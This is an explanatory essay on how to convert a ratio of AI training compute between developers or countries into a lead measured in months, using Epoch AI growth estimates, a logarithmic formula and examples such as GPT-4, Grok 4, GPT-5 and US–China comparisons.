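# Converting a compute ratio into months of lead

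## Compute, growth and what it means to be months ahead

AI developers, and the countries they work in, differ widely in how much computing power they put into training models. People who follow the field usually state the difference as a ratio, such as ten times the compute. Many then convert the ratio into time, as the blogger Scott Alexander did when he equated a tenfold advantage with one to two years. The conversion depends on how fast compute grows. If the compute behind the largest models multiplies by a steady factor every year, a developer with less of it will reach the leader's present level after a certain number of months. That number is the lead, or the follower's lag.

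### Training compute

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of each next token (a word fragment) with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this process takes, measured in FLOP (floating point operations). One FLOP is one multiplication or addition of two numbers in the format that chips use for decimals.

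A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, which many writers shorten to FLOPS. FLOPS is easily confused with FLOP, but the two differ as miles per hour differ from miles. Writers use these terms loosely, and the word "compute" adds to the confusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes in a footnote that people also use it for a processor's speed or for the chips themselves.

Meta published the figures for one very large run. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its biggest model, Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens of text. Anyone can check the total with a rule of thumb from Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a nonprofit institute that keeps a public database of training runs:

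training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes over the data

The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For Llama 3.1, with a single pass over the data, 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is Meta's number. Transformer, a publication about AI, likened 10²⁷ FLOP to an ordinary laptop running for 30 million years. At that rate, the laptop would take a little over a million years to train Llama 3.1.

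Developers often don't release the parameter count or the amount of training text. Compute can then be estimated from the hardware instead, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's peak speed and the fraction of that peak the chips actually reach (typically 30–50% in large runs). For example, training OpenAI's image model ImageGPT took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for roughly 2,500 days. With a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed 30% of peak, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

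Estimates of training compute can be rough. Epoch AI lists 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, but it had only second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Its methods page gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, a class whose 90% interval extends a factor of about 31 in either direction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also drawing on Epoch AI, gives a much narrower interval for the same model, spanning about a factor of five. A ratio between two developers calculated from figures like this one is subject to the uncertainty in both.

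Epoch AI uses "training compute" to mean only the compute for the final training run, not the experiments that came before it. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but likely took more compute in total once experiments are included. So comparing developers' largest models can give a quite different picture of who is ahead than comparing their stocks of chips.

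### Frontier models

Comparisons of this sort usually concern "frontier" models, a term with no settled meaning. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several definitions. Some people mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. Others add that the model could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Governments tend to use a threshold of training compute. Some critics regard the term as hype that distracts from harms already happening.

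The most convenient definition of a frontier model for measuring growth is the one Epoch AI adopted in 2024, which covers any model that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. This requires no judgement about what a model can do, and the threshold keeps rising. In Epoch AI's table of models up to September 2025, the tenth-largest entry had used 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a new model with GPT-4's compute would no longer have qualified, two and a half years after GPT-4 came out. The largest entry, which Epoch AI also names as the largest known training run, was xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Hardware capacity has grown too. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, counted GPT-4-scale runs per month and expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 by the end of 2027.

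### What "5x a year" means

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5x per year since 2020. This 5 is the growth factor, g, the number by which compute multiplies each year. If the largest run of one year takes 10²⁵ FLOP, the trend gives 5 × 10²⁵, 2.5 × 10²⁶ and about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the next three years. Because growth compounds, the total depends heavily on the number of years counted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two figures for growth in training compute by 2030, 125-fold in one place and roughly 3,000-fold in another. Both correspond to fivefold annual growth, the first over three years (5³ = 125) and the second over five (5⁵ = 3,125).

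The factor describes a trend across many models, and no single developer keeps to it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model, released only a year earlier. xAI's training compute grew by a factor of about 1.4 in the five months between Grok 3 and Grok 4, which is slower than the trend.

The same rate often appears in two other forms, and converting between them takes logarithms. The base-ten logarithm of a number, the only kind needed here, is the power to which ten must be raised to give that number. For example, log 100 = 2 because 10² = 100, and log 1,000 = 3. Numbers that are not whole powers of ten have fractional logarithms, such as log 2 ≈ 0.30 and log 5 ≈ 0.70. Logarithms are useful because they turn multiplication into addition, so 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 becomes 2 + 3 = 5. If a quantity multiplies by the same factor every year, its logarithm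 therefore rises by the same amount every year, and its growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

A quantity that grows fivefold each year takes two years to grow 25-fold, because 5 × 5 = 25. Dividing the logarithms gives the same answer: log 25 / log 5 ≈ 1.40 / 0.70 = 2. This method also works when the answer is hard to work out in your head, as with tenfold growth, which takes between one and two years.

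An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or a rise of 1 in the base-10 logarithm. Growth of 5x a year is therefore 0.70 orders of magnitude a year. A doubling is a rise of 0.30, so the doubling time at that rate is 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. The annual growth factor, orders of magnitude per year and doubling time are equivalent, and the table below lists all three for a few rates. The figures for chips and frontier language models come from Epoch AI's dashboard, and the 4x and 10x rows are plain arithmetic.

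| What grows | Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49x | 1.7 years | 0.17 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x | 9 months | 0.40 |
| Anything growing at 4x | 4x | 6 months | 0.60 |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| Anything growing at 10x | 10x | 3.6 months | 1.00 |

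The right-hand column matters most because we divide by it to calculate a lead. Going from 5x to 10x doubles the growth factor but raises the orders of magnitude per year by less than 50%.

### Why people want the answer in months

Epoch AI publishes both compute ratios and leads in months. In November 2026, its *Our latest work* carried an estimate that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, a ratio of about 14 to 1. A few weeks earlier, its *Data Insights* had put the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anybody can download) 6–7 months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity.

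The 14 to 1 ratio compares the two buildings, but a planner can do little with it directly. A lead in months is easier to use because it can be compared with other things that take months. Suppose a government is considering a safety review that would delay each new model by six months. A developer eight months ahead could go through the review and still be in front, while one four months ahead could not. The same comparison works for construction. Gigawatt-scale data centers take about two years to build, by Epoch AI's figures, so a follower who is one year behind and starts building today will still be waiting for the data center a year from now.

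A lead in months can be measured backwards or forwards. The cybersecurity figure is a backward measure, because it compares the score of the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with the level the closed models had reached 6–7 months earlier. A forward measure is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal if the follower covers the same ground as fast as the leader did, but the forward measure is longer if the follower is slower.

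### Better methods, and the question of which rate to use

So far the follower has been able to advance only by using more compute. But the compute needed for a given capability also falls over time through algorithmic progress, as researchers find better ways to build models, train them and choose their training text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a more efficient model as one that reaches the same performance with less compute. Its example is GPT-5, which beats GPT-4.5 on a range of tests despite probably having a smaller training run. For Llama 3, Meta removed duplicate documents and trained other models to pick out high-quality text, and it credits the gains mainly to better and more varied data, along with larger scale. According to a 2024 study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute needed for the same performance has been falling by a factor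 of roughly 2 to 6 each year. At a factor of 3, a capability that takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP this year takes 10²⁵ FLOP next year.

A follower may therefore need less compute than the leader to match what the leader's model can do. Analysts often combine the two trends into one figure, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that raw training compute grows around 4.5x a year and effective compute more than 10x, counting only improvements to pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from bulk text. Adding improvements at later stages, based on an informal estimate from Anthropic, brings the combined figure above 30x.

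If raw compute grows 5x a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude, a tenfold advantage (one order of magnitude) is worth about 17 months. At 10x a year it is worth 12 months, and at 30x about eight, which is below Alexander's range of one to two years. The disagreement is over which growth rate to use. That depends on whether the follower is trying to match the leader's compute or its capabilities, and on how soon the leader's better methods reach the follower.

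## The formula and its assumptions

The same short calculation converts a compute ratio into months of lead, whichever growth rate an analyst picks. It is easiest to follow with raw training compute, before accounting for better algorithms.

### From a ratio to a number of months

Write C(t) for the leader's training compute at time t, with t in years. The compute ratio, R, is the leader's compute divided by the follower's at the same date, so the follower has C(t)/R. Suppose both multiply their compute by the same growth factor, g, every year. After s more years the follower will have

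C(t) × gˢ / R

and it reaches the leader's present level when this equals C(t). Cancelling C(t) from both sides leaves gˢ = R, so s is however many years of growth it takes to multiply compute by R. Taking logarithms gives s × ln g = ln R, and therefore

lead in years = ln R / ln g

lead in months = 12 × ln R / ln g

The symbol ln stands for the natural logarithm, which has the constant e (about 2.718) as its base instead of 10.

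If a leader has ten times the follower's compute and both grow 5x a year, the lead is ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 2.303 / 1.609 ≈ 1.43 years, or 17.2 months. At 4x a year, the denominator falls to ln 4 ≈ 1.386 and the lead rises to 19.9 months. Epoch AI recommends 4–5x a year as a summary of recent growth, and at those rates a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of between 17 and 20 months.

| Compute ratio (R) | Lead at 4x a year | Lead at 5x a year |
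|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 months | 5.2 months |
| 5 | 13.9 months | 12.0 months |
| 10 | 19.9 months | 17.2 months |

Two of these can be worked out without logarithms. A fivefold ratio at fivefold annual growth is a one-year lead by definition, and compute that grows 4x a year doubles every six months.

The base of the logarithm doesn't matter, because changing it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number. For the tenfold ratio with compute growing 5x a year, base ten gives 1 / 0.699 and base two gives 3.32 / 2.32, and both come to 1.43 years.

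Base two has a convenient interpretation, since it counts doublings. A tenfold ratio is 3.32 doublings. At 5x a year each doubling takes 5.17 months, and 3.32 × 5.17 is again 17.2 months. Anyone who remembers the doubling time can use this version:

lead in months = log₂ R × doubling time in months

The formula also works in reverse. If a ratio R is worth s years, compute must grow by a factor of R^(1/s) a year. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years but doesn't give a growth rate. One year would require growth of 10x a year, and two years about 3.2x. Growth of 4–5x falls inside that range, towards the two-year end.

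The same relationship applies outside AI. Pavle Sicherl worked it out to compare living standards. *A New Measure of Disparities in Development* (Sicherl, 1987) defines the "time distance" between two groups as the number of years between the dates at which they reach the same level of some indicator. When the indicator grows exponentially, the time distance is the logarithm of the ratio of the two groups' levels, divided by the growth rate.

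### What happens when the ratio changes

The lead in months is proportional to the logarithm of the compute ratio, so multiplying the ratio by a given factor always adds the same number of months. If compute grows 5x a year, a leader that goes from equal compute to a tenfold advantage gains 17.2 months. Going from 10x to 100x adds another 17.2 months, although it takes far more hardware. Each extra month of lead requires the same percentage increase in compute, about 14% at this growth rate.

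Small percentage differences therefore change the lead very little. Alexander estimates that AI safety laws might add 1–2% to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold American advantage over China to about 9.8x. At 5x a year, that would shorten the lead by four or five days. Alexander also reports a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in which selling advanced chips to China would cut America's advantage from between 10x and 30x to about 2x. If those ratios carried over to training runs, the lead would shrink by 12 to 20 months.

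If an estimate of R is too high by a factor of two, the calculated lead is too long by 5.2 months, assuming growth of 5x a year, whether the true ratio is 3 or 300. That error barely matters to someone asking whether a lead is two years or four, but a developer whose calculated lead is five months may have no lead at all. Epoch AI's compute estimates for models with undisclosed training details are often uncertain by more than a factor of two.

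The lead also depends on the growth rate. For the same ratio, faster growth on both sides shortens the lead, because the follower reaches the leader's current level sooner, and slower growth lengthens it. In Sicherl's data on hourly pay in Finnish manufacturing, men earned 1.37 times as much as women in 1976 and 1.31 times as much in 1981. Even though the ratio fell, women's lag behind men grew from about 7 years to 11 over that period, because wages had almost stopped rising.

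### Two readings of a lag, and a third question

The derivation gave the forward measure of a lag, which Sicherl calls the ex-ante time distance. It depends on how fast the follower grows from now on. The backward measure, Sicherl's ex-post distance, depends on how fast the leader grew in the past. With separate growth factors for the two sides, the formulas are:

forward lag = ln R / ln (follower's future growth factor)

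backward lag = ln R / ln (leader's past growth factor)

If both sides grow at the same constant rate, the denominators are equal and so are the lags. Otherwise the lags agree only by coincidence. In the Finnish case, women's pay in 1981 equaled men's pay 11 years earlier. But Sicherl estimates that women's pay had risen by only about 1.3% a year over the preceding five years, and at that rate women would have needed about 21 years to reach men's 1981 pay.

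Using data up to January 2025, Epoch AI compared the largest language models developed in China with the largest developed elsewhere. Since late 2021, training compute had grown 2.9x a year for the Chinese models and 4.8x a year for the others. Epoch AI calculated that at 2.9x a year, Chinese models would take about two years to reach the level the others had already reached. That implies a compute ratio of roughly eight, which the others would have covered in about 16 months at 4.8x a year. The gap can therefore be correctly described as either two years or 16 months, depending on which growth rate is used.

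The forward figure is also sensitive to how the trend line is fitted. An alternative fit to the same data put Chinese growth at 3.5x a year and shortened the wait to a year and a half. The backward figure needs no growth rate if there is a dated record of the leader's models, because an analyst can look up when the leader passed the follower's present level.

People sometimes hear "17 months behind" as a prediction that the two will be level in 17 months. That is a different question, because the leader keeps moving. If both grow 5x a year from a tenfold ratio, the follower reaches the leader's old level after 17 months and finds the leader ten times ahead again. To draw level the follower must grow faster, and Sicherl gives the time this takes as

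time to draw level = ln R / (ln follower's growth factor − ln leader's growth factor)

A follower growing 5x a year would need more than ten years to close a tenfold gap with a leader growing 4x a year, but it would still pass the leader's starting level in the same 17 months as before.

If the leader stops, the follower catches up after exactly the forward lag, provided that only compute matters and the follower's growth doesn't depend on the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a case in which it does depend on the leader. It assumes that the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's methods. Picking up methods closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so this source of progress slows as the follower gets closer. In the paper's main example, the follower is six months behind by the backward reading but needs 12 months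 to catch a leader that has halted.

Gan took the 12 months from a published scenario and used it as an input to the model, so the example illustrates a mechanism but does not measure one. It also shows how a lead can shrink while nobody's models improve. If both sides pause but keep installing chips, the capability gap stays the same, but the follower could close it faster. In Gan's example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a one-year pause and to 5.7 after two years.

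### The premises

The simple formula, with one ratio and one growth rate, relies on four premises:

1. A model's capability depends on its training compute alone.
2. The leader and the follower grow at the same rate, and that rate is constant.
3. The ratio and the growth rate describe the same quantity.
4. The follower can use its compute as the leader did.

If capability depends on more than compute, the formula still gives a lag in compute, but the lag in capability may be quite different. The table behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, lists 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out a month later. That is a ratio of 7.6, so if compute grows 5x a year, the formula puts GPT-5 about 15 months behind. But GPT-5 scored higher on the index, with 150.0 to Grok 4's 147.4. Epoch AI marks both compute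 figures as speculative, and errors big enough to explain this result are possible, so I would not rely much on this pair alone.

Better methods affect the lead even when both sides get them at the same time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold if everyone benefits equally. But the follower's lag in capability is still shorter than its lag in compute, because matching the leader's present model takes less and less compute over time.

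Some methods help the follower more. The most promising one in the same essay is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is tentatively estimated there to shrink a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. If it let the follower match the leader with a third of the compute, a tenfold ratio would behave like a ratio of 3.3, and the lead at 5x annual growth would drop from 17 months to nine.

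When the two sides grow at different rates, the lead changes from year to year. If the Chinese and non-Chinese trends of early 2025 had continued, the forward lag would have lengthened by almost six months every year. A slowdown that affects both sides equally also makes the forward lag longer than the backward lag. If growth drops today from 5x to 3x a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has what the leader had 17 months ago, but needs 25 months to reach the leader's present level.

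A slowdown is plausible, at least for hardware. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of compute lengthens a project by about a year. On current trends OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but these delays would push that back to about 2035.

If growth stopped being exponential, the ratio alone would no longer determine the lead. For compute that rises by a fixed amount each year, Sicherl's formula calculates the lead by dividing the difference in compute between the two sides by the yearly increase. A follower with 1 unit that adds 3 units a year reaches a leader's present 10 units in three years. At the same rate, going from 10 units to 100 takes thirty years, although the ratio is tenfold in both cases.

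It is easy to take the ratio from one quantity and the growth rate from another by mistake. Alexander's tenfold ratio compares all the computing power in the United States with all of it in China, whereas 5x a year is the growth in compute used for individual training runs. Stocks of chips grow more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's stock grows around 2.2x a year, and at that rate a tenfold ratio is a lead of 35 months, about twice the 17 months given by the growth rate for training runs.

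National totals can also mislead because no single developer has all of a country's chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a companion to the group's scenario of a race between the two countries, puts the United States' share of the world's advanced AI chips at about 75% and China's at about 15%. That fivefold ratio would convert to a 12-month lead at 5x a year, but in the scenario China trails by only three to six months. There, China gathers 10% of the world's total into one project, while the leading American project has 15–20%. The ratio between the projects is 1.5 to 2, which the formula converts into 3.0 to 5.2 months.

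Even if the chip ratio is right, a follower may not be able to use its chips as the leader did. Lin Junyang of Alibaba said in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that Chinese companies already use most of their compute to meet daily demand, leaving little for ambitious research. If a leader puts 20% of its chips into training its next model and a follower can spare only 10%, a tenfold ratio in chips becomes a twentyfold ratio in training compute. At growth of 5x a year, that adds about five months to the lead. Software can have a similar effect. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese-made chips as buggy and poorly documented, so two clusters with the same rated speed may complete different amounts of training.

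The adjustment could also favor the follower. At all three companies Epoch AI examined, final training runs used less than half of the computing budget for research and development. A company that can learn from the leader's results should need fewer experiments and could put more of its budget into the final run. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai, the other Chinese company of the three, does not.

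## How fast frontier training compute grows

The figure of 4–5x a year comes from a 2024 Epoch AI study. The study used compute estimates for 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, more than three times as many as Epoch's previous analysis two years earlier. A model counted as notable if its paper had over 1,000 citations, it had set a record on a well-known benchmark, it was historically important, or a widely used product ran on it.

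Epoch AI plotted each model's training compute against its release date on a logarithmic scale and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the growth factor. To compute confidence intervals, it refitted the line to 1,000 random resamples of the data. An error that inflated every compute estimate by the same factor would raise the line without changing its slope. Errors that grow over time would bias the growth factor, and they could arise because developers have become more secretive about their largest models.

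| Models | Period | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7–4.6x |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9–5.7x |
| Frontier models, without AlphaGo | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6–4.9x |
| Frontier models, with AlphaGo | about 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x | 2.8–4.1x |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4–12.2x |
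| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1–7.3x |

The growth estimate for frontier models depends little on using the top ten, since any cutoff from the top five to the top twenty gives between 5.2x and 5.4x for the whole period. The type of definition matters more. Epoch AI's older definition, which selected models well above the average for their time, gives 3.7x on the same data.

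The choice of dates matters too, because growth at the frontier slowed around 2018. Epoch AI suggests that researchers could scale up quickly at first because early experiments used little of the hardware already available. Beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to assemble. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation, and the size of the slowdown depends on whether the trend includes two unusual systems. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go programs, used huge amounts of compute for their time, mostly to simulate games. Including them raises the early part of the trend line and flattens the rest, so the recent growth rate drops from 4.2x to 3.3x a year. For a tenfold compute ratio, that would lengthen the calculated lead from 19 months to 23. Leaving out the two Go systems seems right when comparing language models, whose training looks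 quite different.

Language models as a group grew much faster, at 9.5x a year, but they started small and were catching up with the rest of the field. Once they reached the frontier, around the time of GPT-3 in mid-2020, growth among the ten largest slowed to 5.0x a year. This estimate is the closest match in the table to how people use the formula today, but it is also one of the least certain. Its interval runs from 3.1x to 7.3x a year, so a tenfold compute ratio corresponds to a lead of 24 months at the low end and 14 at the high end. The study labels this a 90% interval in its text and an 80% interval in its summary table.

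The figures for individual companies are similar, at 5.3x for OpenAI's top models, 4.9x for Google DeepMind's and 7.1x for Meta's. The interval for OpenAI runs from 2.5x to 10.2x. So "4–5x a year" is a judgement based on several overlapping estimates rather than the result of a single fit.

### The check against GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

Epoch AI tested the rate by projecting forward from GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, to the two largest models known in 2024.

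| Model | Projected at 4x a year | Projected at 5x a year | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra (December 2023) | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

The training compute of both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra fell between the two projections. The implied growth rate is about 4.5x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 4.3x a year from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra.

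This test is weaker than it looks because the study's data ran to May 2024 and so included the period the projections were meant to predict. Epoch AI therefore repeated the exercise using only models from before GPT-3, and found growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Projecting at 3x and 7x a year puts the largest model of March 2023 between about 6.5 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 is well inside that range, but the range spans a factor of more than ten. A forecaster in 2020 would have been roughly right but would have had little basis for choosing 4x over 6x.

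Grok 4, released in July 2025 and trained with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, provides a later check on the growth rate. On that estimate, training compute grew 4.3x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, and 3.9x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, but the rate since GPT-3 would still be between 3.7x and 4.9x because the error is spread over five years.

### The current figure

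Epoch AI's dashboard, as updated in November 2026, shows training compute growing 5x a year for the five largest language models at each date. A summary on its website gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x, much narrower than the interval for language models in 2024.

The update may contain less recent information than its date suggests. According to the dashboard, the trend has risen by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. At 5x a year, that growth takes 5.7 years, from the start of 2020 to the autumn of 2025. Growth through November 2026 would give a factor closer to 60,000. This isn't conclusive, because 10,000 is a round number, but the largest run Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4, which also suggests that the 5x mostly describes models up to 2025.

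Costs provide a rough cross-check. On the same dashboard, the cost of training rises 3.5x a year and the computing performance that a dollar buys rises 1.49x, so the compute in a run should grow by 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2x a year. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, multiplies annual growth of 2.6x in spending by 1.35x in performance per dollar to get 3.5x, and adds that a somewhat lower figure is also plausible. Most of the disagreement is about how fast spending on training runs has grown, which outsiders have to estimate.

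### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A training run can use more compute by using more chips, running longer or using faster chips. Epoch AI measured how quickly each factor has grown since 2018 among the ten largest models at each date. The intervals below run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the last column is calculated from the medians.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Interval | Share of growth |
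|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69x | 1.50–1.91x | 41% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53x | 1.37–1.71x | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41x | 1.36–1.48x | 27% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the factors multiply. Multiplying the three medians gives growth of 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI found by measuring training compute directly. The figures differ because many models lack data on at least one factor. Among models with data on all three, the product grows 4.3x a year.

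Developers have also run their chips at a higher fraction of peak speed. Epoch AI found that this fraction grew about 1.1x a year, but from only 22 models, and left it out of the breakdown. These gains couldn't add much for long, because a run that already gets 40% of its chips' peak speed could improve by a factor of 2.5 at most.

Longer training runs will probably stop adding to compute growth first. In a separate analysis of 38 large language models released since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time had grown about 1.4x a year, and estimated that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile. A developer that starts a run now commits to today's chips and methods, while a competitor that starts later can use better ones.

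A little calculus shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a run must finish on a fixed date, and that chips and methods together improve by a factor of eʳ each year. A run lasting L years performs more operations the longer it is, but it also has to start earlier, with worse chips and methods. Its value is therefore proportional to

L × e^(−rL)

which is highest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware performance per dollar 1.35x. That makes r = ln (3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's central estimate, which has an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

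On past trends, training runs would reach that length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Faster algorithmic progress would bring the limit closer, as Redwood Research also points out. If algorithms improved 10x a year, the same calculation would give a best length of 4.6 months, and runs would get shorter.

If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth of 5x a year would fall to 5 / 1.4 ≈ 3.6x. A tenfold compute ratio would then equal a lead of about 22 months instead of 17. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, either by building bigger clusters or by spreading one run over several sites.

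But the number of chips can't keep growing at this pace forever either, because someone has to pay for them, power them and house them. On Epoch AI's dashboard, the cost and scaling trends continue through 2030. Grok 4 cost roughly $500 million to train, and five more years of growth at 3.5x a year would bring the cost of the largest run in mid-2030 to about $260 billion. Construction also takes time. The largest data center on the dashboard, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), and Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be growth of about 2.2x a year in the largest site, which is close to the past growth from more and faster chips combined (1.69 × 1.41 ≈ 2.4x) but not enough to also replace the growth that came from longer runs.

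Growth in chip speed has no comparable deadline, but it contributes the least. At 1.41x a year, faster chips alone would take almost seven years to increase compute tenfold.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

The trend describes the largest training runs. For several years these runs also produced the best models, but that has been less reliably true since 2024.

Earlier generations of OpenAI's GPT models each used around 100 times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining to continue the pattern. OpenAI instead focused on post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to solve problems and follow instructions, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for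 pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering, and extra post-training compute suddenly became very productive.

Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. A model might once have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, it could reach the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same spending on post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough figure from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

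That explains how a smaller run could beat GPT-4.5, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, which should have been better still. According to Epoch AI, post-training at that scale would have required more experiments and more high-quality data than OpenAI had time to produce. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, including Anthropic, whose models had been consistently better at coding.

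Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it after eight months, and further increases would then require much larger runs overall. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

GPT-5 was an extreme case, but most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their compute grew less than 1.6x a year, while the largest runs grew 5x a year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly outperform smaller rivals.

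This can make the formula badly wrong about a compute lag. If a follower in September 2025 had a third of the training compute of one of those state-of-the-art models, the formula would put it eight months behind, assuming growth of 5x a year. But the follower would have no more compute than GPT-4, which OpenAI released 30 months earlier. It might still be close behind in capability, since methods had improved a great deal in the meantime.

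### What is known about the models of 2026

The pattern continued after GPT-5. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Ho thought better training data was the most likely explanation.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026, gives Anthropic's record of its pretraining progress and states that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some with considerably less. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), attributes the same figure to Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said these included some models that advanced the frontier. He also said that many recent gains came from better algorithms and that people outside the company generally overestimate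 its training compute.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) says the total includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Even so, most of the year's Claude models are far below the trend. If the largest training runs had kept growing 5x a year after Grok 4, the largest in December 2026 would use around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times the 10²⁶ FLOP that most of those Claude models stayed under. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would have used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4, after roughly three and a half years.

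A shortage of money doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. At Grok 4's cost per operation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $100 million, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that goes to serving customers and running experiments, but a company with this much hardware could quickly enlarge its training runs if it thought the results would justify it. Growth could therefore return to the old trend or exceed it for a while.

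Something like this may already have happened at OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) reported how well OpenAI's pretrained models predict text from the company's own code. The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

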